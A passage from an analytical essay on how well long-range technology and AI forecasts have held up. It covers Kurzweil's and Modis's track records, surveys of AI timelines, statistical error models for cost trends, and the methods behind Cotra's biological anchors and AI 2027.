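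Dividing a forecast into separate predictions can still distort its score. One of Armstrong's volunteers gave the example of two linked sentences in which Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first as false and the second as true, so Kurzweil got half marks for roads although the only surprising part of the forecast had failed. Another reader pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance, one for each successive minute, and nearly all of them would succeed or fail together.

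Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance, since a detailed prediction can go wrong in many ways. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. However, nobody knows how well other informed people would have done in 1999. One reader remembered marking, in high school, which of the book's predictions seemed right. A few dozen copies marked this way would provide a useful comparison.

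### The same book, twenty years on

Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. About 24 percent of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true", and about 65 percent were "false" or "weakly false", including the half of all assessments that were "false".

The fall from 42 to 24 percent suggests that Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate twenty years ahead than ten, although different people graded different statements. He did especially badly on virtual reality. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements. They judged all five false, and most concerned lifelike images or touch at a distance. They gave the best grade to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. The prediction they graded second-best was more impressive for 1999. Kurzweil had foreseen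 that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases recorded practically everything they did.

Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions may have been early. A reader noticed that two of them, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true in 2020 because of a pandemic. The technology had been available for years before that, but most people had preferred to meet in person. It is hard to decide how much credit Kurzweil deserves, because he was right that the technology would make remote meetings possible but wrong about how people would choose to use it.

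Other readers suggested that Kurzweil might be ten years too early, or that everything might take twice as long as he expects. On the first view, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029, and on the second, in 2039. Volunteers could check both by grading the same statements again. But many of the predictions will stay true once they become true, so his score would probably rise even if neither view were right.

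### Why hit rates are hard to compare

The 7 percent comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. An article praising Kurzweil's 86 percent record had cited the same list. Luu was a stricter grader than Armstrong's volunteers and used a different set of predictions, so the two results do not measure the same thing.

Kurzweil's forecast about life expectancy is one of the clearest failures Luu describes. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. Life expectancy would then rise faster than people aged. Luu found that the increase at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries, which is weak evidence of how far medicine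 can extend the longest lives. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

Luu also graded other forecasters. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, while the programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent. Caplan mostly bet against other people's rash predictions and made very conservative ones himself. His score shows good judgement about which bets to take, but someone who wanted to know what technology would look like in twenty years would learn little from his predictions.

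Luu concluded that the accurate forecasters had deep knowledge of their subject and learned from their mistakes, while the inaccurate ones applied a few big ideas to everything. The comparison can't establish this, though it is plausible. Luu took the futurists from Wikipedia's list and, when all of them had poor records, added more successful forecasters from memory. Luu acknowledged that this could bias the comparison, since people remember such forecasters partly because they were right. Luu also praised the "uncanny accuracy" of Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft, although their predictions were too vague about dates to score. This is much the same credit that Kurzweil wants for predictions that come true late.

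### Modis's forecasts by the same standard

Modis deserves equally strict treatment. The table sets six forecasts that he made with S-curves, or retold in 2012, against what happened.

| Subject | Modis's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US deaths caused by AIDS | Levels off at 2.3% | Close to the curve until about 1995, then fell |
| Internet users in the US | Stay at about 72% of people | About 90% |
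| Internet users in the EU | Not much above 67% | About 90% |
| Internet users in the rest of the world | Reach a ceiling of 33% in ten years | More than 60% by 2022 |
| US GDP | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | Growth averaged about 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, up from 1.9% in the previous ten years |
| Transistors on a chip | At most about 25 billion | 92 billion on a laptop chip in 2023 |

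The AIDS forecast succeeded, although a strict grader might call it only weakly true because the share later fell. It was also more likely to be included in the table than the other forecasts, because Modis already knew it had succeeded when he retold it in 2012 but could not yet know how most of the others would turn out.

His forecast for internet use outside the United States and the European Union was the most specific of the six and the least accurate of his three internet forecasts. He expected the share of people online to rise from 18 to 33 percent. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that tracks internet use, estimated that about 5.3 billion people worldwide were online in 2022. Without the American and EU users, that total amounts to more than 60 percent of people elsewhere, nearly twice his figure of 33 percent. By 2025 the agency's worldwide estimate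 had reached about 6 billion.

Modis had added that the share would not stay low forever. He expected the number of users in Africa, China and India to grow by a large factor after a long wait for the necessary infrastructure. He was right about the growth but gave no date for it, so a grader who denies Kurzweil credit for being "essentially correct" should also deny Modis credit for this.

The GDP forecast failed too. If the economy had passed the midpoint of an S-curve in 2013, its annual increases in constant dollars should have begun to shrink. Instead, they have on average been larger than before. The earlier decade included a severe recession, which makes the later growth look better, but the later period included a pandemic.

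Modis did no better than Kurzweil on these six forecasts. He mostly erred in the opposite direction, repeatedly expecting growth to stop too soon. The longer waits between milestones that he predicted in 2002 have also not appeared so far. Six forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that using S-curves did not prevent large errors.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

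*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a much larger group of forecasters. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature dating back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when a machine would match human thinking, and Armstrong and Sotala converted each of those 95 into a single date.

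They used the dates to test two popular jokes about AI forecasts. One is that people always predict AI will arrive just before they die, presumably because they hope it will save them. The data did not support this. The other is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, and this was the most common range in the forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil, I. J. Good and at least three other people were therefore counted both as experts, when they gave no reasons, and as non-experts, when they did.

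In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong. He pointed out that Katja Grace of AI Impacts could find it only because they had published their data.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

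| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although some are very small. AGI researchers gave early dates most often, perhaps because they know more about the subject, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table cannot show which group is more accurate.

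No collection of predictions about human-level AI compiled in 2012 could have contained a success, because nobody had yet built it. Every predicted date that had passed was wrong, and every other date was still open. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, many of the predictions made around 2010 that it was 15 to 25 years away will be correct, though identical predictions from the 1970s were wrong. The failures show that earlier forecasters were too optimistic, but they give little help in judging the most recent predictions.

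In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30 percent of the time after five minutes of conversation. No computer had done this by 2000. If the chatbot that in 2014 convinced a third of the judges it was human counts, his 50-year forecast was 14 years too early. That would be impressive, but people remember the forecast because Turing was famous, and nobody has counted the similar forecasts from 1950 that failed.

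### Studies of technology forecasts in general

Researchers can reduce this kind of selection by collecting forecasts from many sources before checking how they turned out. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues did so in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013). They recorded nine features of each forecast, including its subject, its method and how far ahead it looked. Only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods and had shorter time horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

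The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Kurzweil's record gives a different impression, but futurists who write popular books may be more optimistic than most forecasters.

Fye and colleagues also measured how much interpretation each forecast needed before anyone could check it. Forecasts in government documents needed the most but succeeded about as often as the others, so at least in that sample, vaguer forecasts were not judged correct noticeably more often. A researcher who interprets a forecast after the event may still unintentionally favour a reading that makes it true or false.

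Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked experts to grade forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that armies would have by 2020. The experts found them quite accurate overall. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon or armour.

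A reader who looked over Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 noticed a similar pattern. Many of the software predictions, such as live captions and machine translation in ordinary conversation, had come true within the previous few years, but carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon chips. Software may be easier to forecast because a developer can send a new program to millions of people at once, while new hardware needs factories. Neither comparison tests this explanation directly.

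The good results for military technology may also be partly due to who made the forecasts. Armed forces plan decades ahead and pay for much of the equipment they expect to use. A forecaster in the 1990s who knew what the military was already developing had a large advantage over someone guessing which gadgets consumers would want. Kott and Perconti's graders also had to rely on public information, though they did not find this much of a handicap.

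Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy was more cautious about studies that score old technology forecasts. The forecasts rarely included probabilities, and without them nobody can check whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Most studies also didn't compare the forecasts with those of a simple rule, so a high success rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Tetlock and colleagues' study of 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders used both probabilities and simple rules for comparison, but it didn't cover forecasts of what new technology would do.

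### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Sarma and colleagues identify the same gap in AGI forecasting, which has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against. But forecasters can be tested on earlier steps towards AGI, and many have recently underestimated progress on these.

In its 2022 tournament, which produced the estimates of extinction risk discussed earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about nearer events. It asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high school students. The institute reported in a 2025 follow-up that AI experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance of happening by 2025, and forecasting specialists 2.3 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On the Brier scale, where 1 is the worst possible result, those forecasts score 0.84 and 0.95. Both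 groups also underestimated how well AI would do on several standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

These forecasts looked only three years ahead, so they are not long-range. But they show that the specialists' excellent record on other subjects did not help them foresee rapid progress in AI. Their habit of expecting change to be slower than enthusiasts claim, which usually serves them well, may even have made their forecasts worse.

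In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The surveyed researchers' combined forecast was that AI would not have a 50 percent chance of doing so for more than twenty years. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026, about three years after the survey.

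A single early success is strong evidence against the forecast compared with one that had put the event in the 2020s. It does not prove that the forecast was badly calibrated, because a 50 percent chance within twenty years allows a small chance within three. The question was also easy to resolve, since mathematicians had agreed on exactly what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone proved it.

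Forecasters had begun to revise their dates before then. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, to 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI shrank from 50 years to five. They consider the trend more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction. But these methods are not fully independent, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably influenced nearly everyone who makes such forecasts.

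A large revision in one year suggests that the earlier forecasts were unreliable, but it doesn't show that the new ones are right. The clearest errors so far are in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer and developers can train a system on problems with known solutions. These errors are weaker evidence that forecasters have underestimated progress in work such as nursing or management, where it takes longer to tell whether someone has done a good job.

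## Whether the uncertainty of a long-range forecast can be estimated

A forecast that misses by ten years can still be useful if the forecaster warned that an error of that size was likely. Modis was therefore right to ask for estimates of uncertainty. But a long-range forecast can go wrong in at least four ways, and most methods of calculating an uncertainty range account for only some of them.

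Suppose someone works out how fast solar panels have become cheaper over the past twenty years and extends the trend to 2050.

1. Prices jump about from year to year because of shortages and gluts, and they will keep doing so. This is noise.
2. Twenty noisy years give only an approximate rate of decline, and a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the price by 2050. This is error in the estimated constants.
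3. The price may depend on how many panels factories make rather than on the date, or it may be approaching a floor. In that case the forecaster has chosen the wrong model.
4. The model may have worked for twenty years and then stop working, perhaps because of a trade war or a new material. In that case the process itself has changed.

A longer record usually gives a better estimate of the model's constants, but it does not reduce future noise. It also may not show that the model is wrong or that a change is coming.

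### Simulated S-curves

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how precisely a forecaster can estimate the ceiling of an S-curve. They fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data, varying the size of the measurement errors and how much of the curve the data covered. If the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the estimated ceiling was less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence for the same case as 95 percent, which halves the stated chance of a larger error.

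Data from early in the curve are much less informative. Suppose a quantity follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and a forecaster measures it three times at equal intervals, which is just enough to determine the curve. The table shows the ceiling the forecaster would calculate if the last measurement were wrong by 5 percent.

| Level at last measurement | True values | Ceiling if last value is 5% low | Ceiling if last value is 5% high |
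|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of ceiling | 58.8, 200, 500 | 840 | 1,210 |
| 9% of ceiling | 6.2, 24.4, 90.9 | 490 | 16,000 |

If the last early measurement were 6 percent too high, no finite ceiling would fit the data. More measurements would help, but the estimate could still be much further above the true ceiling than below it, so a single percentage cannot describe the uncertainty well.

The simulations cover noise and error in the constants, but they cannot show how often an S-curve is the wrong model, because S-curves generated all the data. Modis uses Microsoft to show how much the choice of model can matter. A forecaster can fit an S-curve to the company's quarterly revenue, assuming it is here to stay, or to its total revenue since it was founded, assuming it will eventually disappear. Modis calls the two forecasts "dramatically different". He favoured the one based on total revenue, unless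 Microsoft underwent a major change, but neither fit has an error estimate that accounts for choosing the wrong one.

Real data can also be worse than simulated data. When Modis updated his curve for AIDS in the United States after ten years, he found that the figures he had originally used had changed by up to 80 percent. He also warns that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, so he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. This may well improve his forecasts, but an error calculated for an ordinary fit does not apply to a ceiling chosen this way.

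Even with this precaution, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years. Two critics, Golden and Zantek, publicised the failure. Modis replied that 18 percent was within the expected error, which is a fair defence of one forecast. Someone would have to check many of his ranges to find out whether they are wide enough in general.

Modis excludes most changes in the process by stating that his forecasts hold under "natural circumstances", meaning that only the kinds of event already present in the data occur again. If competitors launched powerful new products throughout the historical period, another such product gives no reason to doubt the forecast, but a nuclear war would. This condition is sensible, but the stated error does not cover events without precedent, and most readers want to know how far the forecast may be from what happens,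 including such events.

In 2012, Modis predicted that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 percent, but he gave no range. Use had already passed half that ceiling, so the rule of thumb from the simulations would have given a range of about 26 to 40 percent, far below the actual share of more than 60 percent.

### Backtests of sixty-two technologies

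A backtest can measure errors that a simulation leaves out, because real technologies need not follow the forecaster's model. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, aluminium and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. The paper backtested six formulas on these records, starting from many different dates.

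The best known of these is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Goddard's law relates cost to the number of units made each year, because large factories can produce more cheaply. The other three are Wright's law with a one-year delay and two formulas that combine the simpler ones.

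Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. William Nordhaus's formula, which combined the two, fit past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison. It had enough adjustable constants to fit the noise as well as the trend. This is direct evidence that a formula can fit past data well and still forecast poorly.

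The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. A forecaster would therefore have gained more from knowing which technologies were erratic than from choosing the best formula.

Wright's and Moore's laws performed so similarly because total production usually grew exponentially. If the total doubles every five years, a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling is the same as a 20 percent fall every five years. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. The choice between them then matters a great deal, for instance to a government deciding whether to buy large numbers of solar panels to make them cheaper.

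Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The range widened from a factor of two either way in 2020 to a factor of about five in 2030. These ranges show only the typical size of the error, so the researchers expected many outcomes to fall outside them.

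### A formula for the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the error from a simple model called a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random amount n:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + μ + nₜ₊₁

The random amounts average zero and have a standard deviation of K. They accumulate, so an unusually expensive year raises the starting point for every later year.

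The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times this average. It can be wrong for two reasons. The future random changes add up to an unknown total, and since they are independent, their variances add to τK². The estimated drift is also wrong, by an amount with variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that error by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The two errors come from different years and are independent of each other, so the total variance is

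K²(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from noise, and τ²/m comes from estimating the drift. The two are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period covered by the data. At longer horizons, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rate of progress.

For solar panels, K was 0.15, so a typical year's change differed from the trend by about 15 percent. With 20 past changes and a horizon of 5 years, the variance is 0.15² × (5 + 25/20), and its square root is 0.375. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 times that, or 0.735, on either side of the forecast. Since y is a logarithm, the limits of the range are the forecast cost multiplied and divided by e^0.735, or about 2.1. At 40 years the same calculation gives a factor of 25.

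Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. To get as many tests as possible, they based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value.

The researchers explained the excess by assuming that part of each year's random change carries over into the next, so that good and bad years tend to come in runs. They chose the strength of this effect to match the observed errors. After this adjustment, the spread of the errors agreed well with the theory at nearly every horizon. The table shows how much the adjustment matters for the solar example.

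| Years ahead | 95% range, independent years | 95% range, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ×/÷ 2.1 | ×/÷ 2.6 |
| 10 | ×/÷ 3.1 | ×/÷ 4.6 |
| 20 | ×/÷ 6.4 | ×/÷ 12 |
| 40 | ×/÷ 25 | ×/÷ 80 |

At a decline of about 10 percent a year, panels would cost about one fifty-fifth as much after 40 years. A factor of 25 either way would still leave them less than half as expensive as today at worst. With a factor of 80, the range includes panels that cost more than they do now. (Allowing for the fact that the forecaster must also estimate K would widen both ranges somewhat.)

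Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of solar data, which narrows the range of likely outcomes. They forecast that solar panels would probably keep getting about 10 percent cheaper every year, and estimated a chance of about 5 percent that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

This is much better evidence about uncertainty than a good fit would be, but the researchers estimated the strength of the carry-over partly from the same errors that it was then used to explain. When they instead averaged the values they had estimated for each technology, the carry-over was less than half as strong, and the predicted errors were too small. They had also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They judged this from the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so the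 results describe technologies already known to have improved.

There is also little data for testing forecasts at long horizons. Only nine of the 53 records were long enough to test a 20-year forecast, and only the one for milk was long enough to test a 40-year forecast. The factors in the last row of the table are themselves extrapolations, because researchers have checked the formula at shorter horizons but can hardly check it at that one.

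### From uncertain costs to uncertain dates

The same formula can give a range for the date when a technology will reach some level. The faster the technology improves, the narrower the range of dates, because a given error in the cost corresponds to fewer years of improvement.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast has milestones of 10¹⁷ and 10²⁶ calculations per second per thousand dollars, which are 40 years apart at the sixteen-month doubling time he reported in 2024. If his trend since 1939 supplies 84 yearly changes and is about as noisy as the price of memory chips, for which Farmer and Lafond found a K of 0.38, the 95 percent range is about 11 years either way, or 15 with carry-over. Counting from the early 2030s, the wider range puts the later milestone between the late 2050s and the late 2080s.

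The year 2045 lies well outside that range. But the calculation assumes that computing power will keep growing at the same average rate, so it cannot rule out a new technology that makes growth much faster.

### Later tests of cost forecasts

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) extended the formula to Wright's law and tested it on 51 products and technologies. Wright's law produced only slightly better forecasts than Moore's law, even though the researchers gave it an advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. In practice, the forecaster would have to predict production too, which would add another error.

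Their formula also implies that a forecast becomes less certain if production grows faster than before. The part of the variance that comes from the estimated constant rises with the square of future growth, so it quadruples if the growth rate of total production doubles. With 20 years of steady past growth and a 10-year horizon, doubling the growth rate would double the total variance. A programme to build much more of a technology may therefore lower its cost but also make that cost harder to predict.

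Forecasts from these models have also done well against those from experts. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The experts' ranges for 2030 costs still tended to be narrower than the models' ranges.

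Nearly all the forecasts, from both models and experts, underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change in the energy sector, where new policies and market forces affected many technologies together. Because of these shared causes, the six technologies provide less evidence than six independent tests would. In the earlier backtests, however, progress at horizons beyond about ten years was slightly slower than the model predicted, so shifting every forecast in one direction would not correct both errors.

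A technology with little history may have no trend to extend. Sievert and colleagues developed a way round this in 2024, described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. They asked experts how complex a design was and how much engineers had to customise it for each site, but not what it would cost. They then projected costs from the rates at which similar technologies had become cheaper. They report that when they tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. All of these technologies succeeded, however, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works for ones that fail.

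Forecasts can differ with the choice of model even when forecasters agree on the constants. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that different reasonable assumptions about who learns from whom led to materially different costs at the same learning rate. Suppose manufacturers have built 8 gigawatts of one design and 1 gigawatt of another, and that cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of experience. They then build 7 more gigawatts of the second design. If its makers learn only from their own production, their experience doubles three times, from 1 to 8 gigawatts, and the cost falls 49 percent. If all makers already share what they learn, total experience rises only from 9 to 16 gigawatts, and the cost falls 17 percent. An error estimate calculated within either model would not include the difference between the two.

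### Roodman's distribution for world output

Some forecasters have calculated probabilities for much larger changes than a fall in the price of solar panels. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), David Roodman, an economist who worked at Open Philanthropy, did this for the whole world economy by fitting a random model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE or earlier. Growth in the model can speed up as output rises, as in von Foerster's population equation, but random shocks push output above or below its expected path. The model therefore produces a range of possible futures, whereas von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years was based on a single assumed curve.

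In Roodman's model, output almost certainly becomes infinite, which he calls an "explosion", and the median year for this is 2047. Many economists would instead expect growth to settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and fewer countries can catch up by copying technology from richer ones. Roodman calls the economists' view the inside view, based on present conditions, and contrasts it with the outside view, based on the long historical record.

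Roodman (2026) reports that most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the predicted probabilities were right, only about a fifth would fall in that band. The close match suggests that the model exaggerates random variation, or that estimates of ancient output are smoother than actual output was. The model was also fitted to these same observations, so the comparison is not a backtest.

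The forecast depends even more on what the model leaves out. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) explains that the infinities disappear if the model also includes natural resources that the economy can use up. An explosion may then lead to a collapse. The simpler model also had trouble reproducing the steady growth of recent decades, the part of the record that people who expect 2.5 percent growth rely on.

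Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest and that the range of credible futures is wide. His model supports that conclusion much better than it supports a particular year, and he does not treat 2047 as a reliable date. The probabilities around 2047 apply only if his equation is right, and adding one more variable to it changes the outcome from infinite wealth to possible ruin.

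### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to include uncertainty about the model itself in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train such a system, and then when somebody would be able to afford it, given cheaper computers, better algorithms and larger budgets.

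Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. For others, which fell in between, she assumed a neural network roughly the size of the brain and varied the amount of training it needed.

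The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. If the computation that a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, doubles every year, these two anchors imply dates about 56 years apart. Cotra combined the anchors by giving 5 percent of the weight to the lifetime anchor, 10 percent to the evolution anchor, and most of the rest to the neural network anchors. She reserved 10 percent for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough. The resulting median date was around 2050.

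This method deals with the choice of model more openly than a single fitted curve does. Readers who think AI can learn as efficiently as a child can increase the weight on the lifetime anchor and see how far the date moves. But the weights came from Cotra's judgement, and there is no record of similar forecasts to show whether they were good. In 2022, after two years of new evidence, she moved her own median by ten years, to about 2040. A change that large is reasonable if the evidence is strong, but it also shows how provisional the original estimate was. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

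The table compares how these methods deal with each source of error.

| Method | Noise and estimated constants | Choice of model | Change in the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debecker and Modis's simulations | Covered | Left out | Left out |
| Farmer and Lafond's formula, adjusted to backtests | Covered | Partly, because the errors came from real technologies | Only if changes are no larger or more common than in the data |
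| Roodman's model | Covered | Left out | Only acceleration and shocks that fit the equation |
| Cotra's anchors | Covered by judgement | Covered by judgement | Partly, through assumptions about budgets and algorithms |

### When the trend itself changes

Farmer and Lafond did not model sudden changes of trend, but such changes occurred in their data and contributed to the errors they measured. They also found that forecasts improved with more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If the rate of progress had often changed abruptly, old data would have made the forecasts worse. So for the technologies they studied, abrupt changes were not common enough to make extrapolation useless.

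Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, by how well each predicted data the researchers had held back. Three of four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This kind of test is good for choosing between curves, but it can detect an acceleration only after the acceleration has begun.

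An ordinary error range can fail badly when a trend changes. Suppose that some measure of AI progress has improved every year, and a forecaster uses the last four yearly gains and the random-walk formula to predict the next one. If those gains typically differed from their average by half the average, a 95 percent range, widened to allow for the small sample, would extend up to about 2.8 times the average gain. If progress then became seven times as fast, the result would fall far outside the range. The range would have included that result only if the past gains had typically differed from their average by about 1.7 times the average, and data that erratic would not have allowed anyone to be confident that there was a trend.

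Forecasters can allow for breaks in a trend by estimating how often they happen. If trends of a certain kind break at random about once every twenty years, a trend has a 78 percent chance of lasting another five years but only a 14 percent chance of lasting another forty. The forecaster could then combine the range for an unbroken trend with the sizes of past breaks. That would require a large collection of comparable trends, including ones that stalled, and it still could not account for unprecedented kinds of change.

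### Stated errors in physics

Physicists underestimate their errors too, although they can repeat their experiments. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more accurate values. The old values were off by more than their stated errors far more often than they should have been. Physicists had estimated the scatter in their measurements well but had underestimated systematic errors, such as those caused by a faulty assumption about their equipment.

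The speed of light is now fixed at 299,792.458 kilometres per second. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796, with a stated error of 4, and the current value falls within that range. In 1941 he replaced it with 299,776, with the same stated error. He had more measurements by then, but the new value was too low by about 16 kilometres per second, four times the error he stated. Several experiments had agreed on a figure that was too low, and their agreement made it look reliable.

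Physicists discovered the mistake within a decade because they found another way to measure the same quantity. In the late 1940s Louis Essen used microwaves in a metal cavity and got a value close to the modern one. Technology forecasters can compare different models, but they can't measure the price of solar panels in 2050 until that year, so an error shared by all the models may stay hidden until then.

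## Who checks long-range forecasts

Other people can look for mistakes in a long-range forecast well before its date arrives. Journals do this through peer review, in which an editor asks other researchers to assess a paper, usually before publication. Much of the criticism of AI forecasts now appears on blogs and forums instead.

### Reviewers in the singularity debate

The five board members of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* who reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book could criticise it but could not make him change it. In a small field, the people who know a subject best are also often rivals. Modis was well qualified to judge the milestone charts because he had collected the data behind them, but he was not neutral, since he had already drawn the opposite conclusion from that data.

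The journal published Modis's own forecasts, but the BBC's *Horizon* found them "too speculative". According to Modis, the scientists at the BBC also used the word "singularity" only for mathematical functions and phenomena such as the Big Bang, so they may have objected partly to his vocabulary. Neither response shows whether the forecasts were good. The journal accepted a comparison of curves in which Modis had chosen some of the errors arbitrarily, and *Science* published the equation under which the human population becomes infinite in 2026.

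An editor can also make a work worse. Modis knew the milestone data best, and his passage on fading memory is one of the best criticisms of it. Readers would have lost that criticism if the editor of the 2012 volume had managed to keep the passage out.

### How AI 2027 produced its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It covers only a few years, so people can already compare much of it with events. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explained that the story's dates had roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

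An appendix used a computer model to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply as a person. The model relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The simpler version of the model worked like this:

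1. Each forecaster chose the time horizon that would amount to a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Eli Lifland chose ten years.
2. The model started at 15 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate, and doubled the horizon until it reached the target. The first doubling took about 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40 percent to steady doubling and another 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last.
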